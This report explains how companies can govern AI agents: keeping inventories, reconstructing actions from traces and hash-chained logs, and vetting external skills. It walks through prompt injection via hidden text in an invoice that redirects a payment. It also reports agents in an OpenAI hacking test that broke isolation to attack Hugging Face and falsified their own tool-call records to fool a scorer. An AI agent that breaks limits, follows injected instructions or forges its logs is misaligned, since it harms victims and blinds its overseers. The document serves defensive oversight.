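# Governing AI agents in companies: visibility, traceability, control and the trustworthiness of external skills

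## What are enterprise AI agents, skills and the four principles?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search internal documents and update business records. Many agents load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for particular tasks. Some companies write their own skills, while others download them from public registries such as ClawHub, where outside developers publish them.

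Attempts to govern these agents commonly use four principles. A company should know which agents it has (visibility), be able to reconstruct what they did (traceability), be able to limit and stop them (controllability), and admit only outside skills it has reason to trust. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, instead built its January 2026 framework around three ideas, which a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq lists as controllable, accountable and verifiable.

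In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's accounts department uses an invoice agent. The agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, checks each one against purchase orders, and drafts a payment in the accounting system. A clerk reviews the drafts and releases the payments. Most invoices arrive as PDFs, so someone in the department installed a PDF skill from a public registry.

### The agent loop

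*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt, one long text containing standing instructions, a description of every available tool and the user's request. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command and report the output. The harness, not the model, executes the call, then appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the run and returns control to the user.

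The request to the invoice agent might be "process this morning's invoices". The model requests a list of new messages, and the harness fetches it. The model then requests the first attachment, the purchase order with the matching number, and a new draft payment of €4,200 to the supplier's account. Each request depends on the previous result, and nobody wrote the sequence beforehand. An ordinary payment script, by contrast, would follow the same steps in the same order every day.

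Runs vary a lot in length. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small software repair that takes four turns. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass. Bigger jobs take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says there can be hundreds. Anyone setting a limit should know that Anthropic's documentation counts each trip round the loop as a turn, while OpenAI's counts the whole run from request to answer as one. Anthropic's developer kit sets no limit on turns or spending by default, though the company recommends a budget for agents in production. A run doesn't necessarily end when a rule blocks a tool call. The model receives the rejection as that call's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

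A chatbot can use the same model as an agent, but it has no means to act. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is tedious, but it gives the user a chance to notice a wrong step. An agent carries out the steps itself, so that chance disappears unless the company builds it back in.

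Agents also introduce a different kind of error. The Mondaq commentary distinguishes saying something wrong from doing something wrong, as when a customer service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, while its closing message mostly signals that the run is over. Similarly, "I drafted three payments" is only the model's description of what happened. The actual drafts are in the accounting system, and their number might differ.

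Some agents also keep running after the conversation ends. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses the security of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent platform, as an example of systems that hold state over long periods, take in outside content and change their environment. In such a system, a false entry in the agent's memory can cause harm in a later task.

### Tools and skills

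An agent reaches a company's systems through tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting them. The manufacturer would put a program called an MCP server in front of its order database. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, the agent's software requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a formal definition of the expected inputs for each. The model chooses a tool on its own, based on those descriptions and the user's request. The software sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the form of any approval step to whoever builds the agent.

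Every such call crosses a boundary between the agent and another program, where a company can check it. The version of the protocol released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes this easier by putting the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without parsing the rest.

A skill adds know-how rather than a connection. In an example from Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025), MCP gives the model access to a database, and a skill teaches it to filter by date range before querying. Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025 (Willison, *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, 2025) and published the format as an open standard in December.

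The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a description (at most 1,024 characters) of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions that follow are in ordinary prose and can take any form. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the full body of SKILL.md, which should be kept under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a real PDF skill, much like the one the invoice agent would need. Its SKILL.md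 points to a separate file on filling in forms, and its folder includes a Python script that extracts form fields from a PDF. The agent can run that script without loading the script or the PDF into the model's working text.

This is efficient, but it also creates risks. The model selects a skill based on a description written by the skill's author, and the agent may then run code that the model has never read. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this code runs with the agent's own permissions. Unless something else prevents it, the invoice agent's PDF script can open any file that the agent can open. The harness will record the command that starts the script, but not necessarily what the script does after that, and there is no server in between where the company could block a particular step.

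Liu and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the consent gap. A user approves a skill once, and that approval then covers reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections without further prompts. The format also has an experimental field, "allowed-tools", in which a skill lists tools approved in advance, though support varies between agents. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any from less trusted ones before use.

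### Prompt injection

Standing instructions, the user's request, emails, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as text in the same prompt. Codex labels items with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but these labels only guide the model and cannot prevent it from following the wrong text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a fraudster might send the manufacturer an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the new account should go into the draft. The clerk would see a normal invoice, while the agent would also read the hidden line. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Greshake and colleagues (2023) for this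 indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker needs no direct access to the model and only has to place text where an agent will fetch it. The Mondaq commentary gives other variants, such as an email that induces an internal agent to send customer data to an outside address, or a calendar invitation that makes an approval agent more likely to approve payments. Attacking through a malicious skill is easier still, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the attacker does not need to disguise them as data.

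### The four principles as claims

The four principles become useful when a company restates them as claims about its own systems that someone can check. Until then, a principle such as "agents should be visible" is an aspiration that no observation could disprove.

A company has visibility if it can name every agent now running, who owns it and what it can reach. Its claim to visibility is false if even one agent is missing from its list of agents or one entry is out of date. For example, the list may show that the invoice agent can only read the mailbox, although an administrator has since let it send mail as well.

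Traceability means that, for any action an agent took, the company can reconstruct what the agent did, on whose authority and with what effect. An auditor can test this by picking a payment at random and asking why the money went to that account. Answering requires the original invoice, the text that the PDF script extracted from it, the purchase order and the name of the clerk who released the draft. Saving only the model's final prompt is not enough, because after a long run it may lack the step the auditor needs. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted.

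A company that calls its agents controllable claims that they cannot take actions it has ruled out, and that someone can halt an agent that is already working. The first claim is false if the invoice agent can release a payment by itself, and the second is false if the agent keeps drafting after the accounts manager has switched it off. A limit can also apply to only part of what an agent does. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies for running commands. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A company's claim that its agent runs in a sandbox may therefore cover the agent's commands but not its database access.

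A company can have visibility, traceability or control without the other two. The manufacturer might keep a complete list of its agents but no logs of what they do. Or its accounting system might log every draft under a clerk's login while nobody in the IT department knows that an agent is using that login. Neither the list nor the log would prevent a bad payment. A rule in the accounting system that rejects any automated draft above €1,000 would constrain agents even if nobody had listed them or recorded their actions. A product with a dashboard of agents provides visibility if the dashboard is complete, but a buyer should not assume that it also provides traceability or control.

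The claim about external skills is that every skill the company admits does what its description promises and does nothing harmful besides. Guo and colleagues offer notation for the first part. For a skill *s*, let D(*s*) be the set of capabilities that its documentation declares and C(*s*) the set that its code implements, where each capability is a pair of a resource and a level of access to it. A skill with no undeclared powers satisfies

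C(*s*) ⊆ D(*s*).

Suppose the PDF skill's documentation declares ⟨local files, read⟩, but its code implements both ⟨local files, read⟩ and ⟨network, send⟩. The skill fails because ⟨network, send⟩ is in C(*s*) but not in D(*s*).

Passing this check does not make a skill trustworthy. The check compares documentation with code, but Liu and colleagues stress that a skill can also direct an agent to do harm in plain language, without any suspicious code. Guo and colleagues add that individually harmless skills can do damage together, when misleading output from one triggers a risky step in another. A skill may also break the claim without its author intending harm. Liu and colleagues count careless developers among the sources of danger, along with attackers who take over a previously sound skill.

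### Four grades of support

How much to trust such a claim depends on who checked it and how. Suppose the registry lists the PDF skill as safe. If it gives no evidence, the claim is a vendor's statement. If the registry scanned the skill and published the result, the claim has the stronger support of a vendor's own test. If a university team downloads the skill and watches it run on an isolated machine, that is an outsider's test. A year of the manufacturer's network logs, with the skill in daily use, would be a record from real use.

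Statements differ in quality even within the lowest grade. One endorsement in the July announcement from Model Context Protocol comes from a co-founder of Runlayer, which helps businesses deploy agents. He promises "a simpler, safer foundation" for doing so, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove him wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation, a tool on an agent's "disallowed" list stays blocked whatever the other settings are, which a customer could test in an afternoon. Bolin's remark about the limits of the Codex sandbox is also a vendor's statement, but admissions like this deserve more credit than assurances, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent a gap in its own product.

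Each claim gets its own grade, so one paper can receive several. Liu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in 31,132 skills from two marketplaces that they do not run, so their findings about those skills are an outsider's evidence. Their paper also gives accuracy figures for SkillScan, the scanner they built for the study, and there they are reporting on their own product. Guo and colleagues ran their own auditing tool, SkillProbe, on 2,500 skills from ClawHub and found that over 90% of the most popular ones failed. They are academics, but they built the tool and set its standard for failure, so the very high failure rate could mean that the skills are dangerous or that the tool is too strict. Somebody else would have to examine the same skills to settle which.

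Unlike tests, records from real use show what has actually happened. Liu and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run 80 to 90% of tactical operations autonomously. The campaign shows that the misuse of agents is not hypothetical. But such records mostly cover failures that someone noticed, and mostly omit attacks that a control stopped quietly or that nobody detected. One good record can therefore refute a claim like "our agents cannot release payments", but a lack of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence for that claim, particularly at a company that keeps poor logs.

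## Does an organisation know which agents it runs?

Many companies probably do not know which agents they run, although nobody has measured how many such companies there are. The available figures come from surveys of managers about their own companies and from internet scans, which find running agents but usually not their owners.

### What an inventory entry holds

An agent inventory is a list with one entry for each agent. SAP, which sells software for keeping one, uses the term "agent sprawl" for what happens when teams create and connect agents faster than the company can list them, assign owners, control permissions and retire the ones it no longer needs. In an emergency, an entry should tell someone who has never heard of the agent whom to call and what the agent could have touched. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

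| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The accounts manager, by name, with a deputy |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and draft payments |
| Model | Name and version, and the account that pays for it |
| Tools | Read the mailbox, look up a purchase order, create a draft payment |
| Skills | PDF skill, with its version, the registry it came from, and who installed it and when |
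| Data and systems reached | Supplier invoices and bank details, the order database, the accounting system, all files on the machine it runs on |
| Status | In use, with the dates of the last check and the next one |

The skills row is the most likely to be blank, since someone in the department installed the PDF skill without asking anybody. The data row is also easy to get wrong. The invoice agent does not need most of the files on its machine, but the PDF skill's script can open them, so they belong in that row. Status matters because a forgotten agent may still have access to the mailbox.

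The company also has to decide what counts as an agent, or it cannot tell whether its list is complete. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran with the vendor Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Alliance remarked that the estimates showed confusion about what an autonomous agent is. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, but its announcement includes neither a definition of an agent nor a method for the forecast. A figure that large makes sense only if it includes small assistants that employees set up for themselves, which many companies would not think to list.

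### Finding agents that nobody registered

Some agents can register themselves. SAP's inventory accepts "agent cards", machine-readable descriptions in the format of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, according to the company's *Optimizing IT Spending Through Application Rationalization* (2025). It can also import entries from the registries of SAP and other vendors. This reduces manual entry but covers only agents that someone has chosen to describe. To find the rest, a company has to look for traces on devices and in network traffic, access grants and spending records.

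A device scan lists the software on each company computer. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes how its customers can find OpenClaw in such a list and check from outside which copies accept connections from the internet. The scan misses personal laptops, rented servers and agents that run inside an online service. It also depends on knowing what to look for, and OpenClaw went by three names (Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw) within a week in January.

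Network traffic can reveal an agent because the harness contacts the model on every turn. A burst of forty requests to a model provider in ten minutes looks more like an agent than a person typing questions. But the company sees only traffic that crosses its own network. An employee working from home may not use that network, and a model that runs on the employee's own machine produces no such requests. The requests come from the vendor's servers when an agent is a feature of an online accounting package.

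Mail, file and accounting systems usually keep a list of the outside programs that users have let in. This is probably the most useful place to look, since an agent without access to any systems can do little harm. But the list misses agents that borrow a person's access. If a clerk runs an agent in a browser where she has already logged in to the accounting system, the system records the agent's actions as hers. The section on permissions discusses giving agents their own identities. Spending records are cruder. They show subscriptions and usage bills on company cards, typically some weeks late, and miss free accounts, personal cards and agents bundled with software the company already pays for.

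Combining these methods helps because each misses different agents. Suppose the clerk rents a small server with her own credit card, installs OpenClaw on it and connects it to the invoice mailbox. The device scan, traffic logs and expense reports would all miss the agent, but the mail system's list of connected programs would probably show it. CyberDesserts (2026) similarly points out in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that a company scanning its own internet addresses from outside cannot find an agent on a personal cloud account, even if the agent holds work passwords.

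### What companies report about themselves

The most detailed survey comes from SAP LeanIX, the part of SAP that makes its inventory product. In March 2026 it questioned 228 IT decision-makers and enterprise architects, the people who keep track of a company's systems. All of them worked for SAP LeanIX customers, and 70% were in Europe. The headline figure, that 98% of companies have deployed agents or plan to, includes only 44% that were using them, along with 40% that were experimenting and 14% that had plans.

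Asked "To what extent do you have visibility into the following in your organization?", 49% of the survey's respondents reported visibility, "even if only partial", into the agents in use or the AI features of existing applications. SAP later wrote that less than half of the organisations had "visibility into an inventory of AI agents". This doesn't quite match the responses, since someone can know about a few agents even if no inventory exists. The much lower figure in the survey's headline, 17%, concerns how agents perform and whether they comply with the rules.

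These answers come from architects, who may know less about their company's agents than their colleagues do. Only 34% of the companies involve their architecture team in managing agents, while 63% of respondents think architects should lead that work. An architect left out by the IT department might truthfully report no visibility even if the company has a good list of its agents.

Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed many more people but asked a vaguer question. For *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, it questioned 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing agents, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges*. Deloitte wanted to learn about organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so the 21% does not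 describe companies in general. It also does not measure visibility, because a respondent could call a model mature if the company had a policy and a committee, even if nobody had listed its agents.

Gartner's figure is lower still. Its April 2026 announcement states that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, but gives no sample or date. The number appears to come from a survey of 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, at organisations with at least 250 employees. Gartner (2025) reported that 13% of them "strongly agreed" that they had the right governance structures. The 13% therefore excludes anyone who agreed only somewhat, and that group could be large. When the same survey asked whether agents would replace applications, 12% agreed strongly and a further 34% somewhat. Gartner's release doesn't report how many agreed somewhat on governance.

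The 49%, 21% and 13% come from three different questions, so they do not show a trend and cannot meaningfully be averaged. Wording also affects what a single figure means. SAP's *Business Value of AI Is Spiking, Driven by Increased Adoption* reports that 69% of businesses "either agree or are unconvinced" that they are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. That total combines those who see a problem with those who are not sure there is one.

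Managers who are asked whether they know all their company's agents can only report the ones they have heard of, which by definition excludes the unregistered ones, and better wording would not fix this. A company that has never looked for unregistered agents may feel more confident than one that looked last month and found six.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If the 68% and 82% figures cover the same respondents, at least half of them claimed strong visibility and had also found an unknown agent.

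The 82% figure is better evidence than the 68%, because respondents were recalling an event rather than judging themselves. However, the survey was commissioned by Token Security, which has a commercial interest in the result. The Alliance also wrote in its headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents had reported finding such agents, which were then no longer unknown. Frequent discoveries could be a good sign if the company searches every month. The survey does weaken the case for treating a manager's confidence as evidence that the company's list of agents is complete.

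### What scans from outside find

Researchers can look for agents themselves instead of relying on managers. An internet scanner contacts millions of addresses and checks whether the replies match a known program. OpenClaw's control panel runs as a web page, so a scanner can easily recognise it when its owner has left it reachable from the internet.

Cutler's *OpenClaw in the Wild: Mapping the Public Exposure of a Viral AI Assistant* (2026), published by the scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 publicly reachable instances of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cutler found them by searching for the page title of the control panel, and published the query so others can repeat the search. Most of the panels required a token, a kind of password, before showing anything, so people who could reach an instance could not necessarily use it.

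SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, published a larger count on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. A community analysis, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), says the team identified instances by their browser icons and security certificates, and calls the icon method sound. It disputes the claim that OpenClaw is open to the internet "out of the box". An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, while one made through Docker, a common packaging tool, accepts them more widely.

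SecurityScorecard's count kept rising and reached 135,000 that month, according to CyberDesserts. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the rise to new users. That is plausible, but the first 40,000 came from 24 hours of scanning, so part of the increase may be existing instances the scanner had not yet reached.

An executive at Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, said that businesses do not know how many OpenClaw instances they run or which skills those instances have. The company reported on 16 March that 20,471 instances at 13,643 addresses might have security flaws. Lin (2026), in *奇安信发布“龙虾安全伴侣”,破解企业“想用不敢用”难题*, adds that this was nearly 9% of the OpenClaw systems exposed to the internet, which implies a total of about 227,000 if the 9% refers to instances or about 152,000 if it refers to addresses. Qi An Xin released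 the report together with a product for securing OpenClaw.

By the end of March, published totals differed by a factor of eight. CyberDesserts counted 63,070 live instances on Censys on 31 March, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 at about the same time. CyberDesserts compares its figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. That conclusion is shaky because the two figures come from different scanners. The Censys count had nearly tripled since January, but the two Censys queries also differ, so only repeating the same query over time could show whether exposure rose or fell.

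Even a perfect count of exposed instances would not give the share of companies that have one, because scanners detect addresses rather than companies. One address can host several instances, and the addresses often belong to a cloud provider. In SecurityScorecard's first count, 45% of instances were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, where the customer might be a bank or a student. SecurityScorecard also ranked the affected industries, with information services first and manufacturing third, but a ranking by instances does not show what proportion of manufacturers have one.

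The scans also miss every agent that its owner set up as the developers intended. OpenClaw is invisible from outside when it accepts connections only from its own machine, or when the owner reaches it through a protected tunnel. Cutler notes that no authoritative figure exists for how many owners use Cloudflare's tunnels. The clerk's secret agent could easily be among those missed. The counts are good evidence that tens of thousands of people put a powerful agent within reach of strangers. But because they leave out well-secured agents and include those of hobbyists unconnected to any company, they are very poor evidence of which agents a typical company runs.

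### Do bans drive agents out of sight?

Gartner argues against banning agents, which a company might do if it cannot find the ones it has. Gartner's reasoning is that employees who cannot do their work with approved tools "will likely go around the organization's controls" and use unapproved ones, which are riskier. It offers no data for this claim, and no study appears to have tested it.

A ban on agents is not necessarily counterproductive just because some employees would surely evade it. Suppose 100 employees want an agent, and without a ban 70 would register theirs and 30 would not. If 80 obey a ban and 20 use agents in secret, the number of hidden agents falls from 30 to 20. If only 50 obey, it rises to 50. In this simple model, a ban increases the number of hidden agents only when fewer people would obey it than would have registered. Gartner could still be right about the risk if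 the remaining agents move to personal accounts, where the company's scans cannot find them. With a ban, the company also loses whatever the 70 registered agents would have achieved.

The existing surveys cannot show whether strict rules lead to more hidden agents. In the SAP LeanIX survey, 77% of companies restricted agents in some way, but only 49% of respondents had even partial visibility of them, so rules without visibility must be fairly common. The published results do not compare companies with strict rules to companies with lax ones. Such a comparison would not by itself show that strict rules cause hidden agents, because a company might have tightened its rules after discovering many of them.

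CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 11 March the Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Twenty days later, about half of the instances in its Censys count were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts points out that those machines mostly belong to developers and start-ups, whom the ban did not cover, so the count does not show that the ban failed. To learn whether it worked, someone would have to search the affected offices with the same methods before and after the ban.

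The Chinese authorities also told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. A company could ask for the same declarations, with or without a ban, and promise not to punish employees who come forward before a deadline. This would give it at least a partial inventory, which a ban alone does not produce.

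## Can an agent's actions be reconstructed afterwards?

To reconstruct what an agent did, a company needs records that a program made while the agent was working; a complete list of its agents is not enough. Such records often exist. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems and left trails detailed enough for people to work out most of what happened. But OpenAI reportedly took about a week to notice one break-in and nearly two months to document the other.

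### What the trail has to contain

To attribute an action, such as a payment that went wrong, an auditor needs to know which agent and version took it, which user the agent represented, what permission it used, what input it had read, what tool call it made, what the call returned, who approved the action, and which version of each skill was involved.

Suppose the fraudster's invoice, with its hidden line about new bank details, reaches the manufacturer and the trick works. The company pays €4,200 to a stranger, and the real supplier complains three weeks later. A good audit trail would contain these five records:

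| Record | Time | Action and result | Permission or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | Agent fetches an email; gets one PDF invoice, which the trail stores in full | Read the mailbox |
| 2 | 09:02:19 | Agent runs the script in the PDF skill, version 1.4; gets the invoice text, including a line with a new account ending 9917 | Run commands |
| 3 | 09:02:26 | Agent looks up the purchase order; the amount matches, and the supplier's account on file ends 0043 | Read the order database |
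| 4 | 09:02:33 | Agent creates draft payment 881, for €4,200 to the account ending 9917 | Create drafts |
| 5 | 11:40:05 | Clerk releases draft 881; her screen showed the supplier, the amount and the new account | Clerk's approval |

Each record would also name the invoice agent, its version, the model behind it and the clerk who asked for the run.

An auditor would probably work backwards from the draft. It has the wrong account, the order database had the right one, and the wrong one came from the text that the PDF script returned. The line could have been in the PDF, or the script could have added it. To check, the auditor can open the stored PDF with a different tool and run version 1.4 of the skill on it again. If the line is in the file, the attack came by email. If it appears only in the script's output, the attack came from the skill. The auditor needs the version number because the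 skill's author may have replaced the code since.

The other fields matter too. If the trail contained only the clerk's login, nobody could tell whether she or the agent had drafted the payment. The permissions show that the agent never exceeded its authority, so stricter enforcement of existing rules would not have helped. It also matters to the clerk whether her screen showed the new account number or just a familiar supplier's name.

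Even this trail can be incomplete, because the harness may not record what the PDF script does while it runs. If the script also sent a list of suppliers to an outside server, none of the five records would show it. The company would also need logs from the machine or the network.

### Traces and spans

Software engineers already have a format for records like these. A span describes one operation, with a name, a start and end time, some labelled fields and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one job. Software can use the parent identifiers to display the trace as a tree.

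OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for spans and their fields, so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. With the naming patterns in the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, part of the invoice agent's trace would look like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent
├─ chat model-name
├─ execute_tool read_mailbox
├─ chat model-name
├─ execute_tool run_pdf_script
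├─ chat model-name
├─ execute_tool look_up_order
├─ chat model-name
└─ execute_tool create_draft_payment
```

The clerk's approval is missing from the tree. She released the draft more than two hours later in a different program, so an auditor can connect her action to the trace only if the accounting system stored the trace's identifier with the draft.

A trace that follows the conventions can also leave out much of what the auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as it stood in April 2026, requires only the operation type and the model provider for every call to an agent. Software should add the agent's name, identifier and version when available. None of the required or recommended fields covers the user the agent acted for, the permission it used, the approval or the skill version, though a company can add its own fields.

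Software records the text of messages only if someone turns that option on. By default, the manufacturer's trace could show that the agent called the model four times and how many tokens it used, but not the line with the new bank account. This default is defensible because a trail that copies every invoice becomes a store of bank details worth stealing. But a company that wants to explain payments has to turn on text recording and protect the recorded text.

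The conventions also allow sampling, where a company keeps only some of its traces to save money. Sampling works well for finding out why a system is slow, but it is a bad idea for an audit trail, because a company that keeps one trace in ten will probably have discarded the one for draft 881.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. One of these changes replaced the provider field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so an auditor who searches old traces for the new name will miss records. Existing software is supposed to keep using its old version until someone opts in to the new one, so two agents at the same company may use different names on the same day. In June, the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*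 (Wang, 2026), that repository had no official release by 21 August, and the conventions were still marked as "Development".

### Work that crosses platforms

Common names help only where someone can collect all the records, and an agent's work often passes through several vendors' systems. *如何管控企业级AI代理?* (卿云, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes customer data from Snowflake, sends it to another AI service for analysis and then updates a record in Oracle. Snowflake may have a record of what the agent read, and Oracle may have a record of what it changed, but it is unclear who tracks the steps in between. If the updated record is wrong, the error could have come from the analysis, and the company using the agent may not have access to the AI service's logs.

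The invoice agent has a small version of this problem. The mail provider assigns an identifier to the message, the model provider to the request and the accounting system to the draft, each using its own numbering. An auditor can match the three logs by time if only one invoice arrived at 09:02, but would have to guess if 300 arrived in that minute. Passing a single trace identifier through every system would solve this, but only if all the vendors accept and store it. 卿云 notes that MCP and A2A, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, do not automatically provide a complete record. Dataiku, another vendor, advertises a product that monitors agents built with other companies' technology, but it is unclear how much control the product offers over them.

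Authority is harder to trace than actions because an agent that receives permission from a person may hand part of the task to another agent, which may then do the same. In *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (Nashawaty, 2026), Sudeep Goswami, the chief executive of Traefik Labs, argues that authority "should shrink and not leak out" at each handover. The rule is sensible, but an auditor can check it only if the trail includes the permissions that each agent passed on, not just the first agent's permissions. Goswami sells software in this area, and the interview offers no test of whether it works.

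### Detecting changes to the trail

Someone may also edit the trail afterwards. The employee who installed the PDF skill without asking might want to remove it from record 2. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The hash for record *i* combines the record with the hash before it:

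h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i),

starting from a fixed value h(0). Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

A toy version shows how a change spreads. Let each record be a three-digit number and h(0) = 1. To get the next hash, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the record and keep the last three digits. Record 1 is 214, so the first hash is 37 × 1 + 214 = 251. Now suppose the employee changes record 2 from 508 to 509.

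| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 251 | 251 |
| 2 | 508, changed to 509 | 795 | 796 |
| 3 | 377 | 792 | 829 |
| 4 | 120 | 424 | 793 |
| 5 | 963 | 651 | 304 |

Records 3 to 5 are unchanged, but their hashes all differ. If the employee edits the record but not the stored hashes, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at record 2. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the employee could cancel out the change by also altering record 3 from 377 to 340, which brings its hash back to 792. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating edit with SHA-256.

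The employee has an easier option, which works even with SHA-256. Someone who can edit the whole log can also replace the old hashes with the new ones, so that the chain ends in 304. The altered chain is consistent, and nothing inside it reveals the edit. The company therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change. If the external auditor received 651 by email that evening, a chain ending in 304 shows that the log was altered. The auditor can also detect the deletion of records 4 and 5, because the remaining three form a valid chain that ends in 792 instead of 651. But the emailed hash doesn't reveal edits made before it was sent, and it can't restore the original text, for which the company needs a backup.

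A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. If the PDF script sent the supplier list abroad and no program recorded it, the five records and their hashes would be the same as if it had never happened. The chain does not help if a record was false from the start either, because it preserves the record as written.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

False records turned up in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

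METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs these events from the agents' own records. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could establish how the board started, which agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face, and how hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

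The reconstruction depended on the records OpenAI provided. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address, and METR revised its report significantly. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

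To estimate how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. Any company could run a similar check by picking payments from its accounting system and looking for each one in the agent's trail. Unlike a hash chain, this can expose actions that nobody logged.

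At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. Some agents had altered the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. In their written reasoning, the agents aimed to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. Some also considered deleting the log files on their own machines but correctly concluded that these were not the copies that mattered. Records are safer when they come from a system the agent cannot alter. For the invoice agent, the accounting system's log of drafts is therefore better evidence than the agent's own list of tool calls.

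The message board, which was not designed as a log, was less secure. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages. It thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important, but could not rule it out. A hash of the board, stored elsewhere when the attack ended on 13 July, would have shown whether anyone changed the existing messages after that date.

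### Stated reasons and real causes

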